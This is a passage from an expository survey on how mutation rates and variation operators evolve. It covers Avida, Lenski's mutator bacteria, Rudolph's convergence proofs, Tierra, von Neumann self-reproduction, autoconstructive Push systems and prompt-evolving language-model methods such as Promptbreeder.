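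Even with the wait for a beneficial mutation, the lower rate usually lost, which seems inconsistent with how far the rates fell in the long runs. Clune and colleagues give two reasons for the fall. Every change of season starts another wait, which gives low-rate lineages another chance. Each reduction in the rate also makes the next beneficial mutation rarer, which lengthens the wait and favors still lower rates.

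They conclude that a high fixed rate will often beat a self-adaptive one on complex problems. But the experimenter has to find the right rate first, which took 750 runs in Avida.

### Bacteria that evolved higher rates

Populations can also evolve much higher mutation rates, as Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with *E. coli* shows. Since 1988, 12 populations with a common ancestor have grown in flasks with limited glucose, at about 6.6 generations a day. By generation 50,000, six of the 12 had become mutators, with point mutation rates around 100 times higher than before, because mutations had damaged genes that repair DNA or clear away molecules that harm it.

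*Changing Mutation Rates*, a page on the LTEE website, explains how mutators could take over a population even though being a mutator lowers fitness by about 1%. Damage to repair genes continually creates new mutators and selection removes them, leaving perhaps 0.05% of the population as mutators at any time. Each mutator is 100 times as likely as a normal cell to produce the next beneficial mutation that takes over the population, so mutators produce about 5% of these mutations. Bacteria in the experiment don't exchange genes, so when a mutator's beneficial mutation takes over, the damaged repair gene spreads with it. After 14 takeovers, the chance that at least one came from a mutator is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

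This is hitchhiking, and it gets easier as mutators become more common. Once they are 1% of the population, they have about an even chance of producing the next winner. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Maddamsetti and Grant, 2020) agrees that the mutator genes probably spread because they were linked to highly beneficial mutations, not because they were beneficial in themselves. The extra mutations did help the populations adapt. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) reports that the populations that became mutators early gained fitness faster.

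The high rates did not always last. In one population, a mutation had raised the point mutation rate about 150-fold. *Mutation rate dynamics in a bacterial population reflect tension between adaptation* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that later mutations cut this rate by 40–60%, once there was less to gain from further adaptation. Another population lost nearly all of its increase in mutation rate. An extra copy of a short repeated sequence had disabled a repair gene by generation 2,250, and a reversal that restored the gene had taken over by generation 42,250.

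Selection raised mutation rates in these flasks and lowered them in Avida partly because the bacteria had a much smaller mutational load. Their ancestor had only about 0.0005 point mutations per genome per generation, so even at 100 times that rate, about 95% of offspring have no new mutation. At Avida's best rate, fewer than 1% of offspring are exact copies. The bacteria could also still find beneficial mutations without crossing a wide fitness valley. The Avida populations that started at a very low rate did evolve higher ones for a time, which fits the same explanation.

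Bacteria with extreme mutation rates behave more like the organisms in Avida. The lecture on mutator hitchhiking describes *E. coli* with two damaged repair systems and a mutation rate about 4,500 times the normal one. This strain has an estimated 0.9 harmful mutations per genome, against 0.02 for a strain with a 100-fold increase, so the formula gives eventual loads of 59% and 2%. In ten populations grown in low-glucose medium, double mutators that started at about 3% of the population disappeared within 70 generations. Strong selection can reverse this outcome. After a mutator strain had survived three antibiotics in succession, all nine cells that researchers examined carried a second mutator mutation, although they came from the same plate and may have inherited it from one ancestor.

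In 2007 Gerrish and colleagues predicted that repeated hitchhiking could raise the mutation rate until an asexual population died out. Clune and colleagues reply that this prediction appears to assume a fitness landscape without valleys. The bacterial evidence in the lecture is mixed. After about 900 generations, 34 of 150 cells from mutator populations had lower mutation rates than their ancestor, 14 had higher rates, and the rest had changed little.

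### Step sizes that shrink too fast

Even without a load, a program can reduce its mutations too quickly to escape a local optimum. Rudolph (1999), in *Self-Adaptation and Global Convergence*, proved this with a one-variable function that has two valleys separated by a hill. The program seeks the lowest value but starts at the bottom of the shallower valley, and it keeps its current solution until it finds a better one. Since every nearby point is worse, only a jump over the hill can succeed, and every failed attempt shrinks the step size by a constant factor.

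Let pₖ be the chance that attempt k lands in the deeper valley. The chance that the program never gets there is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p_k)$$

This product is greater than zero whenever the sum of the pₖ is finite. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure reduces the chance by a tenth. The chances then add up to 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 + … = 0.1, so the program escapes with a probability of at most 10%, however long it runs. With a fixed step size, the chance would stay the same at every attempt, so the sum would be infinite and escape would be certain.

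The Cauchy distribution produces long jumps more often, but switching to it does not solve the problem. For small steps, the chance of a successful Cauchy jump shrinks in proportion to the step size, so the sum of these chances is still finite. Rudolph (2001) extended the proof to many variables in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*.

Rudolph counts the one-fifth rule as self-adaptation, although its step size is stored outside the individuals. The proofs cover rules of this kind in programs that keep the best solution. Rudolph only conjectures the same result for inherited step sizes and for programs that discard parents. The mechanism also differs from the one in Avida, because a formula shrinks the steps after failures without a lower-rate lineage having to outcompete another.

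A positive lower limit on the step size would restore the guarantee, but it would limit how precisely the program could locate the optimum. Reducing the step size much more slowly also guarantees escape, but makes progress very slow everywhere else. Rudolph prefers to keep the usual rule and add one offspring per generation from a fixed Cauchy distribution. The adapted offspring provide fast local progress, and the fixed one ensures that the program will eventually escape. That may take impractically long, and Rudolph notes that in practice repeated runs from random starting points are often good enough, because the chance that all of them fail falls exponentially with their number.

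### Judging a rate by its best offspring

A more recent remedy, proposed in *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (Kumar, Liu and colleagues, 2022), keeps the mutation rates in a separate population. With 100 solutions to mutate, for example, the program could split them into ten groups of ten and apply a different rate to each group. It scores each rate by only the largest improvement from parent to offspring within its group. The program then keeps the best rate unchanged and fills the remaining places with copies of the better rates, each multiplied by a random factor between one-half and two.

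On the sphere from the previous section, with 100 variables and a starting distance of 10 from the optimum, the average offspring with step size σ ends up about 5σ² farther away. The best step size is therefore zero if we judge by the average offspring, but it is the 0.154 calculated earlier if we judge by the best of ten.

Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version. On any smooth slope, a sufficiently small mutation is as likely to help as to harm, so the average gain is about zero. The expected gain of the best of q offspring is about

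$$c_q\,\sigma\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert$$

where ‖∇f‖ is the steepness of the slope and c_q is the average of the largest of q standard normal draws, 1.54 when q is ten. Since this grows with σ, a rate of zero can't be the best. The proof requires a slope, so it offers no guarantee to a population at the exact bottom of a local valley, which is where Rudolph's program gets stuck.

The experiments compared the method with ordinary self-adaptation, the one-fifth rule and a variant that scored each rate by its group's average. These are the average final scores on three functions of 30 variables from a widely scattered start, where zero is perfect:

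| Function | Best of group | Average of group | Self-adaptation | One-fifth rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley (many local minima) | 1.0 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 3.1 |
| Rastrigin (many local minima) | 150 | 1,517 | 1,109 | 321 |
| Sphere (one minimum) | 0.0 | 501 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Self-adaptation did well on the sphere and badly on the two functions with many local minima, as expected from Clune and colleagues' explanation. Kumar and colleagues suggest that self-adaptation fails because it in effect evaluates mutation rates by their average result. The results on the sphere count against the simple form of that explanation, because evaluating rates by their average result failed there, while self-adaptation did well.

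Kumar and colleagues also estimated which rates were best in the long run. Every 100 generations, they tried ten rates for the next 100 generations and recorded the one that led to the best solution. On most of the larger problems, the rates evolved under group selection stayed close to these estimates, even though group selection is based on results only one generation ahead.

The one-fifth rule did better than this method on the 100-variable Ackley function and at training neural networks to recognize handwritten digits. The method also failed on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Kumar and colleagues attribute this failure to rewards so rare that the program had almost no basis for ranking the mutation rates.

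The rates in this method still mutate and compete, but offspring no longer inherit them along with the solutions they helped produce. The designer writes a fitness function for the rates and must also choose the number of groups. The method reduces to a fixed rate with a single group and resembles ordinary self-adaptation with one solution per group. Performance drops sharply toward either extreme.

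## What happens when programs copy themselves with code that can mutate?

Because a digital organism carries its own copying code, a single mutation can change how all its descendants reproduce.

### The copy loop

The ancestor of every organism in Tierra was a program of 80 instructions, which Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wrote by hand and placed in a block of memory with room for 60,000. Almost any change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a more forgiving language with only 32 instructions. Its programs find places in memory by searching for short patterns of marker instructions instead of using exact addresses. The ancestor can do nothing except reproduce:

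1. It searches for the pattern 1111, which marks its beginning, and then for 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80.
3. It asks the operating system for a free block of memory of that length.
4. It calls its copy procedure, which copies one instruction into the new block and reduces a counter by one. Unless the counter has reached zero, the procedure moves to the next instruction and repeats.
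5. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the new block its own processor. The parent then goes back to step 3.

The first offspring takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813, because the parent measures itself only once.

The copy procedure starts with its own marker, 1100. Flipping one bit in instruction 42 turns this marker into 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. An organism with this mutation calculates its length as 45 and copies only that many instructions, so its offspring have no copy procedure.

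In one run, organisms lost the marker at their end and also evolved a new way to measure their length. They subtracted the address of their beginning from the address of a marker in their middle, then doubled the result.

### Parasites and resistant hosts

The 45-instruction program can't reproduce alone, but it can read and run other organisms' code because Tierra protects an organism's memory only against writing. When the short program searches for a copy procedure and finds none of its own, the search continues into neighboring memory, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If a complete organism is within that distance, the short program reproduces by running that organism's copy procedure.

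Ray called these programs parasites. They harm their hosts only by competing with them. They have less code to copy, which is an advantage when the system favors small organisms. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copy procedure within range. Their failed searches count as errors, which move them up the queue for deletion. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

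Some organisms of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it reproduced for a while and then died out. Parasites and the original ancestor, by contrast, coexisted indefinitely. Ray doesn't explain how the resistance works. A parasite of 51 instructions later overcame this resistance, but 14 other variants of the same length did not.

Another lineage, the "hyper-parasites," exploited the parasites. Hyper-parasites measured themselves again after each copy and did not return control to the program that called them. When a parasite's processor entered their code, it picked up the hyper-parasite's address and length and copied the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct. Shorter organisms then evolved that could reproduce only next to similar ones. Programs of 27 instructions invaded by placing themselves between these neighbors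 and capturing their processors.

These relationships, none of which Ray designed, arose because any program could use copying code that it found. Tierra is therefore a strong demonstration that selection can act on the copying process, but the sequence also depended on Ray's decision to let organisms run each other's code.

### Where the errors come from

Ray built three sources of error into Tierra. The system flipped a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions executed, and another once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also carried out instructions imperfectly, so that adding one to a number occasionally added two or nothing.

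Other changes came from the organisms' own code. A bit flip can't directly change a program's length, but it can make the program measure its length wrongly. Parasites also moved pieces of code between organisms, perhaps because they failed to distinguish live programs from dead or unfinished ones, though Ray had not worked out the mechanism. Once parasites were present, evolution continued even without imposed mutations. To study a community without evolution, Ray had to set the mutation rates to zero and require organisms to produce exact copies.

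In Avida, the experimenter sets the probability of a copying error in a configuration file, unless each organism carries its own rate, as in Clune and colleagues' experiment. *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping* (Hasegawa, 2015) gives a default of 0.0075 per instruction copied. The standard Avida ancestor has 15 instructions, so about 11% of its offspring contain at least one error. A mutation in the copying code can cause further changes that the configuration file does not specify, such as offspring of a different length.

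A fixed error rate per instruction can become dangerous as genomes grow. At Ray's settings, a genome of 80 instructions receives about 0.03 to 0.08 bit flips per copy, but one of 1,000 receives 0.4 to 1. Two Tierra communities died out soon after their most common organisms grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray suggests that hardly any genome of that length could still reproduce accurately.

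### Von Neumann's separate description

Organisms in Tierra and Avida use the same code as the working program and as the material to copy. Von Neumann's design, from the late 1940s, separates the two. A working machine P carries a coded description G of itself. One part of P, the constructor, builds what G describes, and another part copies G. If ψ is the rule for decoding a description, reproduction is

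$$P+G\;\longrightarrow\;(P+G)+\bigl(\psi(G)+G\bigr),\qquad \psi(G)=P$$

The constructor can build any machine for which it has a description, including one more complex than itself. Cells use a similar arrangement, with DNA as the description and the machinery that makes proteins as the constructor.

The design is self-referential because G also describes the constructor that decodes it. A mutation in that part of G can change the meaning of every later description. In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa built an Avida organism on von Neumann's plan to see whether the code itself would evolve this way.

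The organism had 644 instructions. Half made up the working machine, and the other half were its description. One loop read a number from the description, looked it up in a table and wrote the corresponding instruction into the offspring. The number 5, for example, stood for the instruction that requests memory. A second loop copied the description unchanged. The whole process took 52,218 steps.

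In McMullin and Hasegawa's study, the organisms lost the code and became ordinary self-copiers, which had an advantage because they skipped decoding. The researchers had expected the code either to stay the same or to evolve slowly, and they were surprised that a single mutation was enough for this change.

The 30 runs in Hasegawa's thesis suggest that the change was easy but not inevitable over short periods. Organisms with a mutated description took over in six runs, and Hasegawa traced one of these takeovers to a self-copier. The original design remained dominant in 20 runs, although each run lasted only about 29 times as long as one reproduction.

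*Implementing von Neumann's architecture for machine self reproduction* (Baugh, 2015) also reports a lineage in Tierra that turned into self-copiers. Other experiments produced what Baugh calls pathological constructors, which reproduce quickly but have offspring that don't work. They arise when a large piece of the description goes missing during copying. The new organism still has a complete working machine, because its parent built it from the undamaged description, and it reproduces quickly because it has less to decode and copy. Several such organisms at once could fill the memory with useless offspring and destroy the whole population. Self-copiers are less vulnerable because damage usually affects them immediately and stops them from reproducing.

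The code evolved in one set of Tierra experiments, but only by losing symbols. Baugh and McMullin (2013), in *Evolution of genotype-phenotype mapping in a von Neumann self-reproduction*, used a table of 64 instructions, but the organism needed only 28 of them. Over about 250,000 generations, all 36 unused instructions disappeared.

A parent uses its own table to build its offspring's, so it can normally write only instructions that its table already contains. If a mutation replaces one entry with a duplicate of another, the original instruction is lost, and no later change to the description can restore it. Selection removes organisms that lose a necessary instruction but not those that lose an unused one. The inherited code therefore reduced the range of programs that descendants could build. Baugh and McMullin suggest that the duplicates might be beneficial because some mutations in the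 description would no longer change the working machine, but they had not tested this.

These results do not show that a separate description is a poor design in general, because Avida makes self-copying exceptionally easy and gave the von Neumann organisms no benefit to offset the extra work of decoding. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp had earlier noted in *Who Needs Genomes?* that the specific benefits of von Neumann's design remained uncertain. Researchers also disagree about how different the two designs are. McMullin and Hasegawa describe the usual method in Tierra as self-inspection, but Taylor argues in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that it is already genetic reproduction, with much of the process implicit in Tierra's operating system.

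### Survival of the flattest

Even when organisms can't change the imposed mutation rate, they can evolve genomes that suffer less from mutations. Claus Wilke, Chris Adami, Richard Lenski and others studied this in an experiment that Caltech announced in 2001. They evolved 40 pairs of digital populations, each pair from a different ancestor, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the most common organism from the low-rate population reproduced more than 1.5 times as fast as its high-rate counterpart.

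The researchers then made the organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster one won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough. Mutations did less harm to the slower organisms. If fitness is pictured as a landscape, the faster organism sits on a high, narrow peak and the slower one on a lower, flatter peak, so the researchers called the result "survival of the flattest".

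A simple calculation shows how the winner can change. Suppose a fast organism reproduces 1.5 times as quickly as a slow one, but 80% of its mutations are harmful, compared with 40% for the slow one. If harmful mutations remove an offspring from the competition and each genome receives U mutations on average, the fast lineage's growth relative to the slow one's is

$$\frac{1.5\,e^{-0.8U}}{e^{-0.4U}}=1.5\,e^{-0.4U}$$

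This is 1.23 at U = 0.5, so the fast organism wins, and 0.67 at U = 2, so the slow one wins. The winner changes at about one mutation per genome (U ≈ 1).

Selection for robustness is second-order, because a robust genome has no advantage until its offspring mutate. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that at high mutation rates, selection effectively acts on a whole group of related genotypes. A population's average fitness can then rise because its genomes become more robust, even as individual replication rates fall.

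Populations can also respond to a high mutation rate by evolving shorter genomes, which receive fewer errors per copy. In *Evolution of genome size in asexual populations*, Gupta, LaBar and colleagues (2015) ran Avida for 200,000 generations at six fixed mutation rates and let genome length change. Higher rates led to shorter genomes. Genomes also shrank when the researchers switched populations from the lowest rate to the highest halfway through, and grew after the opposite switch. But single instructions in the short genomes often served several functions, so each harmful mutation did more damage. Even in Avida, then, high mutation rates don't always produce genomes that tolerate mutation better.

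### Self-copiers from random code

In the earlier experiments, a person wrote the first self-copier. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. Most of those bytes were not valid instructions. The system had no fitness function. In each round, it joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves again. Instructions and data shared the same memory, so a running program could overwrite itself and its partner.

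Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected self-copiers indirectly, by measuring how compressible the whole population had become. A population full of copies compresses well, while random code does not. These are the results of 1,000 runs under each condition:

| Condition | Runs in which self-copiers took over |
|---|---|
| Random programs, 16,000 rounds | 40% |
| The same, without random mutation and with a fixed sequence of pairings | about 50% |
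| Random programs, 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| Random programs plus one handwritten self-copier, 128 rounds | 22% |

The short runs suggest that self-copiers were rarely present at the start, although a single self-copier often dies before it can spread. Takeovers were just as common without random mutation, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

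The copying method could also keep changing. In an experiment with the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first self-copiers wrote their code through the stack, a temporary storage area. Later programs that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory usually replaced these first self-copiers.

Whether self-copiers took over depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, where a simple self-copier needs only one byte, takeovers occurred in nearly all runs within 1,000 rounds. No takeovers occurred in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest self-copier the researchers could write took 60 bytes. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte self-copier, but still no takeovers occurred, although handwritten self-copiers spread readily in both languages. The experimenters also did not let programs change the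 rules for running code. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this fixed interpreter with Nils Barricelli's earlier artificial organisms, which evolved under norms that defined the rules of interaction.

A follow-up with two of the same authors challenged the idea that interaction is an especially good way to find self-copiers. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested each program directly for self-copying, which also catches self-copiers that die before spreading. They compared interacting programs with a search that simply generated random ones:

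| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as common as those written by interacting programs before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them valid instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instruction group | 94,000 |

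The byte 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one program length apart. With it, interaction needed about 53 times as many programs as random search, although Knierim and colleagues report a roughly 25-fold advantage for random search.

Generating a whole new program changes far more bytes than an interaction does. For a fairer comparison, Knierim and colleagues mutated each byte with a probability between 1/200 and 1/50, close to the rate of change among interacting programs. With the best mixture, producing a self-copier still took fewer programs than with interaction, at most 1.9 million. It took at least 200 million when all bytes were equally likely, and at least 10 million with the mixture taken from the interacting programs. At these rates, only mixtures designed by people required fewer programs than interaction, and the best of them relied on knowledge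 of what a self-copier needs.

Programs must still interact for a self-copier to spread, since programs that mutate separately cannot overwrite one another. Knierim and colleagues also limited how far interacting programs could build on combinations of previously copied code. Self-copiers still appeared, only somewhat more slowly under most limits, but they no longer took over.

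## Can the operators that produce offspring be evolved too?

Programs in Tierra had no task except to reproduce. In genetic programming, an experimenter sets a problem and evolves programs to solve it. The standard variation operators are hand-written, and they replace part of a program with random code or swap parts between two programs. These operators are programs too, so genetic programming could in principle evolve them.

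In *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. He later recalled in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020) that this 1987 thesis applied genetic programming to itself and called this "Meta-Evolution". On OneMax, the bottom level would be a string of bits, the next level a procedure that edits strings, and the level above that a procedure that edits those procedures.

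Every level added in this way needs another level to change it. A designer can end the regress by writing the top level by hand and keeping it fixed, or by letting one level act on itself. In his 1987 thesis, Schmidhuber favored self-application, in which a few initial strategies modify themselves so that better ones can evolve. The system must then be able to inspect and change all its relevant parts, and selection must favor useful changes. He tried this with a small language that could extend itself, but acknowledged that the results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the available computers were far too weak to make one likely.

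### A second population of operators

In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds (2001) avoided an endless series of evolving operators by fixing the top level. The system had 600 candidate programs, 200 evolving operators that changed the programs, and ten fixed operators that changed the evolving operators.

Each evolving operator was a small tree of instructions. It received two parent programs, each with a randomly chosen point marked. Its instructions could move a mark up or down a program, or graft the part below one mark onto the other program. A simple crossover took three instructions: fetch one parent, fetch the other, and graft. An operator with only a fetch instruction made an exact copy of a parent.

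Edmonds divided the fitness of each offspring by the average fitness of its parent programs, and scored the operator that produced them by the average of these ratios. A score above 1 meant that the operator's offspring were, on average, fitter than their parents.

The first trials failed because the candidate programs lost their variety too quickly. To find out why, Edmonds applied each of 200 random operators to 50 pairs of programs. Average fitness rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than choosing good parents alone would have achieved. The spread of fitness shrank by about 9%. Fifty-nine of the operators only made copies. Those that worked like half of an ordinary crossover lowered fitness by about 2% on average but preserved variety well.

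Most changes to a working program damage it, so most operators that change anything score below 1. A copying operator scores exactly 1, so it outranks them. Without a correction, copying operators soon dominated the population. Edmonds had to discount them heavily and remove from the operator language the instructions that destroyed the most variety. The system also averaged each operator's score over three generations and ranked the operators to magnify the tiny differences between them.

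With these corrections, Edmonds tested the method on a problem that is hard for genetic programming. Using only AND, OR and NOT, a program had to report whether an odd number of its four inputs were true. The best of 14 runs with evolved operators found a perfect solution after 36 generations and 28,800 evaluations, compared with 93 generations and 55,800 evaluations for the best of 14 runs with ordinary operators. These two runs are weak evidence of typical performance. With evolved operators, fitness typically climbed steadily and then stopped, whereas ordinary genetic programming kept improving ever more slowly. When Edmonds limited the depth of the candidate programs, progress ended as soon as they reached the limit, at about generation 30. The operators had settled on combinations of instructions that in effect only copied.

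### Scoring a safe operator and a risky one

Suppose a parent scores 10 and three operators are available. One copies the parent. A safe operator produces an offspring that scores 11 one time in ten and 10 otherwise. A risky operator produces one that scores 14 one time in ten and 6 otherwise.

| Operator | Average offspring | Score as a ratio | Expected best of ten offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 10 | 1.00 | 10 |
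| Safe | 10.1 | 1.01 | 10.65 |
| Risky | 6.8 | 0.68 | 11.21 |

If the program keeps only the best offspring, the risky operator is the most useful of the three, even though it looks much worse than doing nothing when judged by its average. Its failures only use up computing time.

This depends on how many offspring each operator produces. If q is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, the expected best scores are

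$$\text{safe}=10+q,\qquad \text{risky}=6+8q,\qquad q=1-0.9^{k}$$

The risky operator beats the safe one only when q exceeds 4/7, which takes at least nine offspring. With three offspring, its expected best is 8.2, lower than a copy of the parent. So judging operators by their best offspring, as Kumar and colleagues later judged mutation rates, requires enough trials of each operator. Edmonds suspected that occasional sharp gains matter more than the average, and suggested rewarding operators for producing such gains and for preserving variety.

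### Programs that build their own children

In autoconstruction, each program builds its own offspring as well as solving the problem, so there is no separate population of operators. The code that builds the offspring is not scored separately. Like an inherited mutation rate, it persists only if selection keeps the program that carries it.

Lee Spector designed the programming language Push partly for this purpose. Push keeps each type of data on its own stack, and code is one of the types, so programs can edit code much as they edit numbers. An instruction that lacks the data it needs does nothing, so randomly altered programs still run. In *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution*, Spector (2010) argues for letting programs choose their own methods of producing offspring because researchers have no idea how best to do this for such rich languages, whereas natural methods of reproduction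 evolved.

Spector presented the first system, Pushpop, in 2001, and *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language* (Spector and Robinson, 2002) described it in detail. Pushpop's programs produced a potential child each time they were tested on a problem. They could also choose mates and use the mates' code, even to compute their answers, which often made evolved solutions hard to understand. Pushpop could solve only fairly simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples. An intermediate system, AutoPush, followed.

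Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, introduced AutoDoG, which separates reproduction from problem solving. Each program has a genome, a linear list of instructions that the system translates into the program. AutoDoG makes a child as follows:

1. It selects two parents by putting the problem's test cases in random order. It keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then the best of those on the next, and so on. A program that is poor on average can become a parent if it excels on the cases that happen to come first.
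2. It puts both parents' genomes on a stack and runs one of the parents. Instructions that normally read the problem's input now do nothing.
3. The running parent edits the genomes with whatever instructions it contains. It can delete or duplicate genes, replace a gene with a random one, or copy a stretch from one genome to another. Random-number instructions, which return a constant during problem solving, now return random values.
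4. The result is a child, which joins the population only if it passes a test of its own reproduction.

### Why exact copies take over

The test in the last step is meant to prevent exact copying. Suppose a program solves the problem reasonably well and copies itself perfectly, while only one in five of a rival's varied offspring matches its parent's score. The copier then leaves five times as many competitive offspring for the same number of births. Its descendants soon fill the population, and evolution stops because they can only produce more copies. Hintze's language models also stopped evolving when they disabled their own mutating line.

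The designer could mutate the copies from outside, but Spector and colleagues object that selection would then no longer favor programs whose own code creates variation. In Avida, for example, organisms could vary their own offspring, but they generally make exact copies and depend on the errors that the system imposes.

Autoconstructive systems have instead kept clones out of the population. Pushpop banned exact copies of the parent, and later systems banned other degenerate forms of reproduction or favored parents from lineages that were still changing. AutoDoG applies a stricter test, in which it mates each new child with itself several times, compares the offspring, and discards them. The offspring must differ from the child and from one another, and they can't all differ from the child by the same amount. If the child fails, AutoDoG replaces it with a random program, and if that fails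 too, with an empty genome.

This rule guarantees varied offspring, but not offspring that differ in how they vary their own offspring. Spector and colleagues say that evolving variation methods ideally requires such differences, and that they were looking for a better rule.

### Results on programming problems

The main test in 2016 was Replace Space With Newline, in which a program must print a string with every space changed to a line break and count the non-space characters. AutoDoG solved it in about 5–10% of runs. Spector and colleagues give about 50% as the best earlier success rate with ordinary operators. Autoconstruction could therefore solve a harder problem than it had before, but it succeeded less often than ordinary operators.

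Spector and colleagues also compared one successful run of each method by counting the edits that separated children from their parents. With ordinary operators, the distance stayed below about 200 after the start. With autoconstruction, half the distances were below 20, but others reached nearly 2,500. The distances formed distinct clusters that appeared and disappeared, which suggests that several methods of reproduction were competing, although Spector and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. The lineage that produced the solution began with a random program that AutoDoG inserted at generation 91 because another child had failed the reproduction test, the experimenters' rule for preventing copying.

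Spector and Moscovici (2017), in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*, reported much better results after three additions:

- Programs received ready-made instructions for operations such as uniform mutation and crossover, and could set their rates.
- After a parent built a child, the system deleted each gene with a default probability of 0.1. Lineages had to add new material to survive.
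- Parent selection favored programs with a younger ancestry.

Of 20 runs on the Replace Space With Newline problem, 75% succeeded within 300 generations and all had succeeded by generation 628. Spector and Moscovici say this rivals ordinary genetic programming, although they also report success rates of up to about 95% for the latter. Part of the improvement may come from human design, because mutation and crossover no longer had to evolve from single-gene edits.

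On the String Differences problem, autoconstruction found three solutions, while ordinary genetic programming had found none despite many attempts. The first solution had evolved to add genes to its children at a rate of about 0.0921, close to the rate of the imposed deletions. If that is the chance of adding a gene at each position, a genome of 100 genes grows to about 109 and then shrinks to about 98 after deletion, so additions and deletions roughly balance. But those runs also used the new instructions and the deletions, so the solutions do not show that autoconstruction alone made the difference.

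### Prompts that rewrite prompts

Large language models offer another way to make an operator heritable, because they can rewrite a text according to written instructions. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, used this to evolve prompts, the instructions that a model reads before it answers a question. If P is a task prompt and M is a mutation prompt, which tells the model how to change P, then

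$$P'=\mathrm{LLM}(M+P),\qquad M'=\mathrm{LLM}(H+M)$$

The plus sign means joining the texts. H is a further prompt with instructions for changing M. One starting mutation prompt, for example, asks the model to repeat an instruction without using any of its original words.

An individual usually consists of two task prompts and one mutation prompt. The model applies the task prompts in sequence, and the individual's fitness is its performance on 100 randomly drawn training questions. The program then compares two individuals and overwrites the worse one with a mutated copy of the better. Like a strategy parameter, the mutation prompt does not affect fitness directly, so it spreads only by being copied along with good task prompts.

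A mutation prompt for making exact copies could not stop all variation in Promptbreeder, because the program chooses at random among nine mutation operators for each mutation. One of them doesn't use the parent prompts and instead has the model generate a new list of hints about the problem. H and the choice among the nine operators are not part of the inherited prompts, so in Promptbreeder, as in Edmonds's system, some of the machinery that produces offspring is not subject to selection.

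On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Promptbreeder's best prompt, essentially the word "SOLUTION", reached 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model. The best handwritten prompt strategy tested on that model reached 60.5%, and OPRO, a rival method with a fixed mutation prompt, reached 80.2%. Promptbreeder also used more kinds of mutation, maintained diversity and drew its questions from the whole training set, so its 3.7-point lead over OPRO does not isolate the benefit of evolving mutation prompts.

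### Language models as operators in 2025 and 2026

Exact copying took over in autoconstruction because selection favored it. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found that language models tend to repeat themselves even without selection. They had a model make 300 successive mutations to a small program for moving through a grid, accepting every valid result. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the remaining variety came from swapping details such as "left" and "right". Ordinary mutation, which replaces a random branch with new random code, did not converge in a comparable way.

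Gurkan and colleagues tried 50 wordings of the mutation instruction and different models. These changes affected how quickly the programs converged but did not prevent convergence, so rewriting mutation prompts may not be enough to keep a search varied. However, the test language was very small, and each chain followed a single program, without the stored alternatives that many evolutionary systems use to preserve diversity.

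Recent systems also assign credit in ways that avoid rewarding copies. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) chooses among several language models and adjusts how often it uses each one. A model earns credit according to

$$\text{credit}=e^{\max(r-b,\,0)}-1$$

where r is the score of the new program and b is the higher of the scores of its parent and the initial program. A copy earns nothing, and neither does a failure, however bad. With the numbers from the earlier example and b = 10, the safe operator would earn 0.17 per offspring on average and the risky one 5.4. *ShinkaEvolve* also has a component that summarizes successful programs and adds advice to the mutation prompt, so the instruction changes during the run without belonging to any individual.

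*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) describes a second wave of systems that adapt the search procedure itself. In one of them, which Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present in *EvoX*, a language model rewrites the strategy for choosing parents, selecting other programs as inspiration and deciding what kind of change to request. EvoX runs a strategy for a window of W attempts and scores it by

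$$J=\frac{(s_{\text{end}}-s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt W}$$

where the two values of s are the best scores in the population before and after the window. A strategy that only produces copies scores zero. If the gain is too small, the model writes a new strategy, based on those that worked well earlier and on the current state of the population.

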